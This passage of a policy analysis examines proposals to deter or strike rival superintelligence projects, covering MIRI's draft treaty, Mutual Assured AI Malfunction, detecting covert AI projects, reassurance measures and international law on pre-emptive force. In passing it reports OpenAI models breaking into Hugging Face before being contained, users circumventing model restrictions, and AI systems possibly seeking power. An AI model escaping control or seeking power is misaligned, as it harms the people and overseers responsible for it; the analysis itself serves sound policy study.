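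That risk will usually be lower. Suppose a project has a 40% chance of reaching superintelligence, a 30% chance of losing control of it if it does, and a 50% chance that everyone then dies. The project then has a 6% chance of killing everyone (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). Attacking it might not remove all of that risk, because someone else could build the same system later. A state that bombed its rival and went on training its own models might not reduce the danger at all, so only a state that has stopped its own training can make the safety argument very convincingly.

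Critics can also point out that governments, companies and other AI systems would try to contain a dangerous system. People contained the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. But those models were far weaker than superintelligence, so containing them shows little about whether anyone could contain a system more capable than every human expert.

The claim is plausible enough for governments to plan around, but "anywhere" overstates it as long as most states lack the chips to train a frontier model. The claim that one project *could* kill everyone is much easier to defend than Yudkowsky's belief that it almost certainly would.

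### Persuading the holdout

It is far too early to conclude that China can't be persuaded. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reports that President Joe Biden and Xi launched a formal dialogue on AI in November 2023. The following year, both countries announced that humans would keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. These commitments required little sacrifice, so they don't show that China would accept a pause, but nobody has seriously offered it one.

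The United States, not China, publicly refused to slow down in 2026. If refusing a pause were enough to justify an attack, American data centres would be the obvious first target. Most Americans who support enforcement against a holdout probably assume the holdout would be another country.

MIRI expects states to join once they understand the danger. If a holdout has competent scientists and has seen the same evidence but still can't be persuaded, the evidence may be too weak to justify a war. But a government might also refuse because it is slow to listen, because it wants the potential gains so much that it ignores good advice, or because it accepts that superintelligence is dangerous but trusts its own engineers to control it. A refusal therefore doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, though an attacker would be risking many lives on the assumption that its own side is right in a dispute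 among experts.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI and suggests alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. If this is right, negotiators should try a different kind of deal before concluding that no deal is possible.

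Time may be the bigger obstacle. The three nuclear powers that stopped testing in 1958 took until 1963 to agree on even a partial test ban. A government with two years' warning might run out of time before learning whether it could persuade its rival. That is a good reason to start negotiating early, when there is little to lose by talking and nobody has to decide whether to attack.

### Finding the project in time

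A secret AI project has fewer distinctive signs than a secret nuclear one. *DoD & AGI Preparedness* points out that AGI needs no enrichment plants and leaves no radiological traces. It needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the world already have. Large data centres are easy to see from space, but satellite images don't show what the chips inside are doing.

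Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a big project with many researchers and chips. A few people trying a new approach on ordinary hardware could escape notice, and work inside a military facility would be hard to observe. The draft therefore relies partly on whistleblowers and offers them and their families asylum and safe passage out of the country.

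It is also much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that an existing model isn't doing forbidden research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this difficulty to matter much. That is harder to believe after Anthropic's demonstration in April 2026, in which AI agents ran a safety research project. Even if a data centre runs only permitted models, those models might now be helping to design a banned one.

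False alarms are another danger. Suppose there are 200 suspicious data centres and one of them hides a superintelligence project. Intelligence agencies flag the real project 90% of the time and wrongly flag 2% of the others. On average they raise 0.9 correct alarms and about four false ones, so an alarm has only an 18% chance of being right. If they wrongly flagged 0.1% of the innocent sites, the chance would rise to 82%. Article XII doesn't specify how sure a state must be before it can call its evidence "credible".

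American intelligence overestimated how close Germany was to an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and how many missiles the Soviet Union had during the Cold War. It made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet nuclear test, which came in 1949, sooner than most American analysts expected.

Evidence usually improves as a project gets closer to success. A state that attacks early may destroy a harmless data centre, but if it waits for better evidence, the dangerous model may already exist, and its developers may have copied it to another site. Rapid AI-driven research could leave very little time between the point when an attack is too early and the point when it is too late.

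Inspectors and satellites would probably spot a huge new site under construction, but an existing data centre could switch to a banned training run with much less warning.

### The fear that China gets there first

Other advocates of force worry less about losing control of AI than about China controlling it. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could do that work on a much larger scale. Anthropic has called the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI "among the greatest threats" to a good outcome, though it did not conclude that anyone should attack China.

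Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that goes further. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and predict that states will stop such a project by cyberattack, or even by bombing data centres and the energy infrastructure that supplies them.

This argument fits Powell's model better than the safety argument does, because the attacker fears losing power. It also gives the target less chance to avoid an attack. Under the safety argument, China could protect itself from attack by stopping its project, and the United States would have stopped too. If the United States instead fears Chinese power, it has no reason to stop its own project, and a Chinese system that worked perfectly might alarm it more than a faulty one. China could also use the same argument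 against the United States, and because China is behind, it currently has more reason to sabotage its rival.

The possibility of attacking Chinese data centres became a public controversy in September 2026, after the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes, who was a national security official under President Barack Obama. The report, dated 27 August, assumes, without predicting a date, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how the United States and China might then behave.

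Stokes advises the US government to run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, but none of the report's nine main recommendations is to bomb China. He also advises the government to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops it first, and to open diplomatic channels with China about AI.

Stokes discusses attacks in the report. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and Stokes' suggestion that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's AGI through infiltration or cyberattacks, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes considered bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration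 Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such attacks, according to 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). He compared this to the way earlier policymakers had learned about nuclear weapons and worked back from the science to the policy.

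The report recommended rehearsing the decision, and at the event its author recommended starting some of the intelligence work that a real decision would require. Neither is a call to attack now, but Chinese officials would struggle to tell contingency planning from preparation for a strike, especially if American agencies began studying particular data centres as targets.

Much of the coverage blurred these distinctions. The headline of The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) was accurate but left out the diplomacy. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, presented an option in the report as a proposal.

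Iranian drones had already struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March, in what The Intercept (2026) described as the first deliberate attack on private-sector data centres in military history.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, warned that striking Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers. He thought it extremely reckless to attack them over what they might do in future. 华侨网 acknowledged that a think-tank report isn't government policy, but argued that discussing such attacks openly makes the atmosphere more hostile. Peng Jiahao, an AI researcher in Shanghai, attributed the talk of attacks to American anxiety, according to 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026).

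The report itself contains two good arguments against rushing to attack. Stokes finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. He also thinks that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because the country would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes fail. In Powell's terms, this lowers *p*, the chance that the rival's AI causes a drastic loss of power. With the numbers used above, a state that put *p* at 40% would do better to wait, since it would expect 34 from waiting and 30 from attacking.

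## Threatened sabotage as a deterrent, and reassurance as the alternative

States can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI without first agreeing on a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a strategy around that threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the research and advocacy group Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Under their strategy, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would disable any power's bid for AI dominance, and the prospect of this would deter powers from trying.

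Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs no treaty because powerful states can already spy on AI projects and disrupt them. In MIRI's draft agreement, by contrast, states negotiate a ban and back it up with force. Under MAIM the powers also threaten each other, so American data centres are targets too, especially while the United States leads in AI.

The threat has several levels. The lowest is spying, which states already do. Next is covert sabotage, in which an insider or a hacker quietly spoils a training run and the developer may not know whether an enemy or a bug caused the failure. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, and then physical strikes on the buildings. A state would start low and escalate only if its rival carried on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar series of steps and suggests that escalation may be unnecessary,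 since the threat alone could lead governments to police their own developers.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend steps to stabilise the standoff. Governments would declare which projects they could not tolerate and how they might respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also disclose what their data centres do, and might eventually let AI tools help inspect them, so that rivals don't attack a site that only runs chatbots.

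### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked to respond, but under MAIM a state has to act before a rival builds superintelligence, when it can only estimate how dangerous the rival's project is.

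In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that it doesn't matter much whether a victim can identify its attacker, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who might carry it out.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he attributes the nuclear peace to the fact that neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

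### Three claims that would all have to be true

In December 2025 Delaney restated MAIM as three claims, assuming that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. Delaney also gave a personal estimate of how likely each claim is to be true.

| Claim | Probability, if the claims above it are true | Some reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China, and many influential Chinese doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence |
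| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear retaliation, or hope to catch up by copying |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or move its AI work to protected sites |

The chance that all three claims are true is about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how each claim could be more likely than not to be true and MAIM could still probably fail. Even if each claim had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true would be only 51%.

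Delaney also separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the advice that they should. Hendrycks and colleagues defend both, but someone could expect China to attack American data centres and want to fortify them to prevent it, or doubt that China would dare and want to leave them exposed to make a slowdown more likely. Whether to fortify them depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help alignment research, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominated.

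### Whether rivals can see what they would have to stop

Spies find it easiest to track chips, data centres and computing power. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that spies who track these can miss better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations. Arnold adds that at least a dozen American laboratories are working on frontier models, so Chinese spies have a lot to watch. Spies who can judge a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so each side has a strong reason to keep the other's spies out.

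Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without MAIM. Intelligence agencies will spy on rival AI projects whatever anyone recommends. Frontier development still takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in enormous buildings that give off a lot of heat, and security at most companies is lax. Agreed inspections could later supplement the spying. This is a fair defence of monitoring, but it doesn't show that states will learn enough to justify an attack.

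The evidence from 2026 mostly makes the problem look worse. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham could measure the sharp acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining only because OpenAI published its figures in November. A rival that only counted OpenAI's chips could have missed the change for most of the year. A spy inside the company would have known, but MAIM would then depend on a few human sources, who can be wrong or lose their access, rather than on buildings visible by satellite.

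AI-run research is even easier to hide. Anthropic's AI-run safety project cost $18,000 in April. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, that buys 7,200 chip-hours, or about 19 days on 16 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. From outside, such a project would look like an ordinary customer's heavy use of AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja worry about a much larger effort, in which a fleet of AI systems designs its own successors. This would probably use a large share of a company's chips, so spies might well hear about it. But satellites couldn't distinguish it from ordinary chip use, and a rival might notice the big training run that follows a breakthrough but miss the research that led to it.

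### Where the red line would be

Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps. A developer can keep each step too small to start a war over and still end up with superintelligence, which Wildeford and Delaney call a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that *Superintelligence Strategy* does name a red line. They call it an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research and development that is fully autonomous rather than done by people with AI assistance. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. If talks fail to make the line clear, a state could use a small act of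 sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed one.

Anthropic's April project shows how blurry this line is. People still set the task, so it wasn't fully autonomous. If people do a little less with each new model, there may never be an obvious time to attack.

Ambiguous threats also deter some acts better than others. Someone who attacks a power grid knows it is an attack, but a company training its next model may think it is doing ordinary business. Governments would have to tell each other which ordinary business activities they regard as threats. The United States and China have not yet even defined the incidents their new alert channel is meant for.

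Another difficulty is that MAIM assumes AI progress will be slow enough for other states to monitor and interrupt in time, as David Abecassis notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if those projections proved too optimistic.

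Suppose a rival's spies need four months to recognise a recursion and its leaders need two more to agree on a response. The rival would then have six months to escalate from warnings to strikes if the recursion takes a year to produce superintelligence, but no time if it takes six months. An earlier red line would leave more time, but the evidence of danger would be weaker.

### Whether sabotage would stop the project

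Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's response to the proposal, doubt that the threat would deter a determined state. Such a state would lose its project whether it halted the work itself or a rival destroyed it, so it might as well continue.

Suppose a state gets 50 points if it stops and 100 if it reaches superintelligence alone, and successful sabotage puts it back at 50. Trying is then better than stopping unless the sabotage is certain to work. If successful sabotage also does 10 points of damage, the threat deters the state only if the chance of success is above about 83%. With 25 points of damage, the threshold falls to about 67%. Sabotage therefore has to do damage beyond stopping the attempt in order to deter, but greater damage also makes the victim more likely to retaliate.

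Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A developer that expects attacks has to spend some of its research money on protection. If the threats focus on the riskiest methods, developers may choose safer ones. And a state that fortifies its data centres, ignores warnings and refuses to negotiate reveals its intentions to its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can build a system they can verify.

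That goal is more modest, and sabotage might achieve it for a while, but it wouldn't erase what researchers know. If algorithms improve as fast as Scher and colleagues estimate, losing two thirds of its chips would set a state back by about a year, even if it never replaced them, as long as its researchers could keep working. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the delay.

*Against racing to AGI* also predicts that better hardware and algorithms will make any such deterrence temporary. It warns that in a long standoff, a state trying to stay competitive while policing its rivals would want AI systems that strongly favour its own side, and that this bias might make the systems more likely to seek power for themselves.

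Wildeford and Delaney suggest that developers could also rebuild what they lose, train models across many sites or move underground. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending everything would also slow the developer down, because it would take a lot of time and money.

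An unsigned comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, apparently by one of MAIM's authors, suggests that states might agree to keep their compute centralised so that each could still disrupt the other. It also counts stealing a model as a kind of sabotage, because theft narrows the gap between rivals. Theft would be less violent than an airstrike, but it would leave two states with a dangerous system instead of one. Leaving models open to theft also fits badly with *Superintelligence Strategy*'s aim of keeping advanced AI away from terrorists, because a model within reach of Chinese spies is easier for others to steal too.

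### The temptation to strike early

Uncertainty could make both sides attack sooner. Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers describes how a state might decide to attack first because it expects its rival to attack if the rival thinks the first state is close to superintelligence. Mazarr also sees a reason to hurry development, because a state that built superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike.

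Fear of retaliation might stop these attacks, but it would also weaken the threat MAIM depends on. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to nuclear retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to rash attacks, but they blame the AI race for this danger. They think that without cooperation, rational states would escalate anyway, and that escalating gradually from small acts of sabotage is safer than a surprise attack. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might go straight to war if it had no other way to disrupt its rivals.

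A frightened government could attack data centres without ever having heard of MAIM, but a declared policy changes what other governments expect. If the United States announced that some Chinese data centres were legitimate targets, China would have more reason to see American spying on them as preparation for an attack. The Chinese reaction to Stokes' much more cautious proposals in September 2026 gives some idea of how China would respond. The United States couldn't avoid the problem by keeping its policy secret, since China has to know about a threat to be deterred by it.

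*Against racing to AGI* also argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that some will always be unaware of it. Training a model is still considered normal, unlike bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change, and remark that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. But in early 2026 Mazarr found that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and Chinese experts expected a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

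### Riding out the transition

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and watch each other closely. The United States would also avoid falling far behind and make its society much harder to disrupt. This might be enough if superintelligence arrives in many small steps and at different times in different fields, because no single moment would then force a state to choose between attacking and submitting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience, rather than on winning the race or restricting its pace.

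The acceleration of 2026 is some evidence against Mazarr's expectation of gradual progress. But even when models improve quickly, people still have to test and manufacture better weapons, so military power could shift more slowly than benchmark scores.

This approach would be hard to combine with MAIM. Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and fortify parts of the American AI industry so that nobody can gain from attacking it. Hendrycks and Khoja treat heavy fortification as a sign that a state may be preparing a bid for dominance. If the United States followed Mazarr's advice while China believed in MAIM, American efforts to protect the industry could provoke a Chinese attack.

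### Reassurance

Fortified data centres make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't remove a rival's reason to attack. Liam Patell and Oliver Guest address that reason in *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), which examines how the United States could show that it would not use AI to threaten other states' survival, even if it became able to. They call this restraint, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down AI development, so reassurance is a clearer name.

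In Patell and Guest's model, a rival attacks if it expects to lose more by waiting than by fighting. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States used AI to destroy it as an independent power, and 20 if it attacked first and removed the threat. It would attack if it thought the chance of being destroyed in this way was above 20%.

For that to happen, a decisive strategic advantage has to be possible, the United States has to get one, and an American government has to use it against China. If China puts these chances at 60%, 70% and 60%, the combined chance is 25% and China attacks. If American reassurance lowered the last estimate to 45%, the combined chance would fall to 19% and China would hold back. But if China were sure that the United States would have such an advantage, the last estimate would have to fall below 20% for China to hold back.

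So reassurance is much easier while the rival is still unsure what AI can do. It may also only need to last until the rival catches up.

Even so, reassurance faces two problems. Patell and Guest call the first the power-shift problem, which is a version of the commitment problem. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might matter little to it once AI had made it vastly richer and stronger. The second is the type-shift problem. A government that sincerely means no harm may change its mind when it becomes powerful, or lose an election to one that does mean harm.

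### Promises and payments

A state can make a promise believable by ensuring that it would be worse off if it broke the promise. Political scientists call this tying hands. For example, the president could publicly promise to respect China's sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would anger voters and allies. A sunk cost, by contrast, is one the state bears immediately and never recovers. Patell and Guest also consider reducible costs, which work like a deposit that the state recovers by keeping its word.

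The table shows what an aggressive government that values domination at 100 would get from keeping or breaking its promise if the cost were 30 or 120 and the deposit were fully refundable.

| Method | Cost of 30: keep / break | Cost of 120: keep / break |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, or a deposit | 0 / 70 | 0 / −20 |
| Sunk cost | −30 / 70 | −120 / −20 |

Tying hands works if the penalty is greater than the gain from domination. It gives even an aggressive government a reason to keep its promise, though it doesn't prove that the government is peaceful. With a sunk cost, the government is always 100 better off breaking its promise, because it has already borne the cost. An aggressive government would gladly accept that cost to avoid a preventive attack and then dominate its rival, so the rival learns almost nothing from it. Future costs that a state must bear whatever it does have the same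 weakness.

It is hard to find a penalty large enough to make tying hands work. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if they thought the United States had gained from it. Other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States. A new president might care less about the country's reputation than the one who made the promise did.

A deposit wouldn't depend on voters or allies. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. But it is hard to say how many chips would be enough to deter an attack, since more powerful AI would make domination more valuable and might make the chips cheap to replace. A United States strong enough to overpower China might also be able to take its chips back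 by force, though it would have to do so before the host destroyed them.

### Making domination impossible

A foreclosure guarantee would go further by removing the United States' option to dominate other states. American AI systems could be built without the abilities needed to design decisive new weapons, or built to refuse to use them against other states' sovereignty, whoever gave the order. If this worked, China wouldn't have to trust American voters or the next president.

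Nobody knows how to build such a guarantee. Users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. China would have to check every American system it knew about and confirm there were no secret ones. Ordinary scientific ability could still lead to dangerous weapons. Each model might help to build the next, so the guarantee would have to survive in all its successors. A later government might also try to remove it. Both of Patell and Guest's problems therefore return, because more powerful AI creates new ways round the guarantee and new leaders may want to use them.

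For the near future, Patell and Guest propose combining several weaker measures rather than relying on any one of these methods. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. Congress could demand closer oversight of secret AI weapons and a say before any first strike.

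These rules would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and finish in a day. Announcing new controls on AI weapons could also convince a rival that the United States was about to acquire such weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would take no comfort from American promises to use superintelligence peacefully. Delaney also finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before building superintelligence that would bind it afterwards. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could build trust deliberately. The sceptics are probably right that nothing could reassure a rival completely. But a rival that only slightly favours attacking doesn't need complete reassurance,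 and the near-term measures would require far smaller sacrifices than a war.

In their 2026 talks, neither the American nor the Chinese government publicly promised not to use AI to threaten the other's survival. Trump's boasts about the American lead do little to reassure a country that fears being left behind.

Reassurance also does nothing about a system that its own developers can't control. China could trust American intentions completely and still want to stop an American superintelligence, because a misaligned one could destroy both countries. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that possibility to alarm even allies. To calm them, the United States would have to either show that it could control the system or stop building it.

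## What international law allows

The UN Charter, which almost every state has joined, forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence" (Article 2(4)). Just Security notes that the International Court of Justice applies the ban to every kind of weapon. The ban on threats is a problem for MAIM even if nobody attacks, because the Court said in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful wherever using it would be.

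The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen and based on a 2024 book chapter, lists the three exceptions to the ban on using force against another state. A state may use force if the affected state consents, if the UN Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. A strike on a holdout state's data centres would have to meet one of these conditions.

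### The Security Council

Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council act against any "threat to the peace", which need not be an armed attack. The Council could declare a reckless AI project such a threat, order every state to cap training, and authorise force against any state that refused. Each decision would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

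A permanent member can veto action against itself or its allies, as Russia repeatedly did to protect Syria. So Chapter VII might work against a small holdout if the United States and China agreed, but it would not work against either of them.

Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for Article XII of their draft, which lets members attack superintelligence projects. They also cite Security Council Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test even though it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But both precedents rely on the Council's authority, while Article XII would let members attack without the Council's approval. Resolution 1718 also didn't authorise force.

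### Striking before an attack

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state may strike first.

Those who think a state may use force before it is attacked usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada in 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River, set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its forces had done nothing excessive. Britain accepted the test and insisted that it had passed.

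Some lawyers think the Charter replaced this test in 1945 and that a state must now wait for the attack to begin. Many others think it may act once an attack is imminent. A UN panel agreed with them in 2004 but wanted states to bring more distant threats to the Security Council. The US government had gone further in 2002, claiming a right to act even if it didn't know when or where an enemy would attack. Few states accepted this claim, and the Council had condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

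Britain's attorney general took a middle position in 2017, saying that a government deciding whether an attack is imminent may consider how likely and serious the attack is, and whether there will be another chance to stop it.

Suppose a government is training a model to use in a crippling cyberattack 18 months from now. After month 12, it will have copied the model to too many sites for bombing to stop the attack. Webster's test would forbid a strike until about month 18, when bombing would no longer work. The British approach might allow a strike in month 12 if the evidence of the planned attack was strong. A strike in month one would be preventive, and only something like the American claim of 2002 would cover it.

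### Can training a model be an armed attack?

That example assumes a government that intends to attack, but most people who want to stop superintelligence fear an accident. An accident can do enormous harm across borders without being an armed attack, as the Chernobyl disaster did when it spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe.

International law may be coming to judge force less by what a state intended and more by the effects of the force. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes this shift and predicts that AI will reinforce it, because opaque systems make intentions hard to establish. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, also examines intention and causation. A focus on effects would do much more for a state whose power grid a runaway system was already wrecking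 than for one that wants to bomb a training run that has had no effects yet.

Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. AI has become far more capable since they wrote, but building a dangerous capability is still different from attacking another state. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and some of these states could kill millions of people within an hour, but possession alone doesn't give other states the right to bomb them.

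A state might instead plead necessity, arguing that only breaking a rule could protect it from grave and imminent danger. In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. Nobody protested, but the ship had been abandoned by its crew and was not on another state's territory. Necessity can't excuse aggression, so it would be a very weak defence for bombing a working data centre in China.

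Some governments claim the right to use force against an armed group on another state's territory if that state is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The United States relied on this doctrine when it bombed Islamic State in Syria. But a private AI company isn't an armed group, and the doctrine also requires an actual or imminent attack. Terranova (2023), in an article on self-defence against non-state actors that also covers AI, suggests dropping the word "unable", which would protect weak states that are trying to control what happens on their soil.

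### MIRI's reading of Article 51

Article XII bases its case for pre-emptive action on Article 51 of the UN Charter. That case is strongest if a superintelligence would be unstoppable, because states could then stop it only before it existed, and a right of self-defence that began afterwards would be useless.

Article 51 also covers collective self-defence, in which states help another that is under attack. Abecassis describes MIRI's agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those former rivals have formed against an urgent common threat. If a project threatens everyone, any member could claim to be defending all the others.

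Hendrycks and Khoja reach a similar conclusion by arguing that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and that sabotage can be a proportionate response. Rehman and colleagues had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja think this "mistakes self-defense for aggression".

Supporters can also find some help in legal writing. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, would allow pre-emptive self-defence against grave threats that are not yet imminent. However, their proposal is about letting AI systems authorise it, and they call their position "highly provocative". The International Court of Justice also declined in 1996 to say whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival was at stake, but that case was about which weapons a state may use, not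 how early self-defence can begin.

The case against MIRI's reading is stronger than the case for it. In 2005, in a case about Uganda's invasion of the Congo, the International Court of Justice held that Article 51 of the UN Charter does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" outside the article's strict limits. Preventing a rival's lead in AI is such an interest unless the rival is about to use its AI in an attack.

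The draft also makes it too easy to accuse a state of seeking superintelligence. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission "shall be assumed" to have that aim. A run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, half the size of the one that produced DeepSeek-R1, would break the limit. Training such a model could not plausibly count as an imminent armed attack. A state that attacked over such a run would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate, but not that anyone was trying to build a superintelligence.

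Scher and colleagues also cite Stuxnet, the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. States can change unwritten law by acting openly in a new way that others accept as lawful. Neither Israel nor the United States has admitted to Stuxnet, so neither has claimed a right to carry it out. Both governments defended the airstrikes as self-defence, but many states and lawyers rejected the claim. These cases show that states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but they are poor evidence that the law allows it.

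Article 51 might cover a strike on a nearly finished system if the attacker had strong evidence that its owner was about to use it in an attack and nothing else would prevent that attack. MIRI's treaty would not change this. An earlier version of the treaty was published by If Anyone Builds It, which acknowledges that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law" and wants experts to review the text.

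### Outsiders, and members who agree in advance

A treaty can't impose duties on a state that hasn't accepted them. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies this rule, which prevents any group of countries from writing laws for the rest. A state outside MIRI's proposed agreement would therefore not breach it by training a large model. MIRI would not require members to enforce the ban against outsiders, but would expect them to help those that did, or at least not obstruct them.

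A state that hasn't joined a treaty can still accept some of its duties separately. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, which would be very important because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.

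The law is less clear on whether members can agree in advance to let others attack them. States sometimes accept such clauses. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey "take action" to preserve Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey cited this clause when it invaded in 1974, but Cyprus denied that the clause allowed force. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide and other grave crimes. In December 2015 the Union's security council approved a force for Burundi, whose government objected. The Union's leaders then decided not to send troops without Burundi's consent.

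A government accused of cheating would probably object too. It could say that the evidence wasn't credible, or that it had withdrawn its consent. States can't make a treaty that permits aggression. Supporters of Article XII could reply that force with consent isn't aggression, but that argument is hard to make when the target's government objects to the attack. It is even harder to make once a state has left the agreement, although the draft would still allow attacks on former members.

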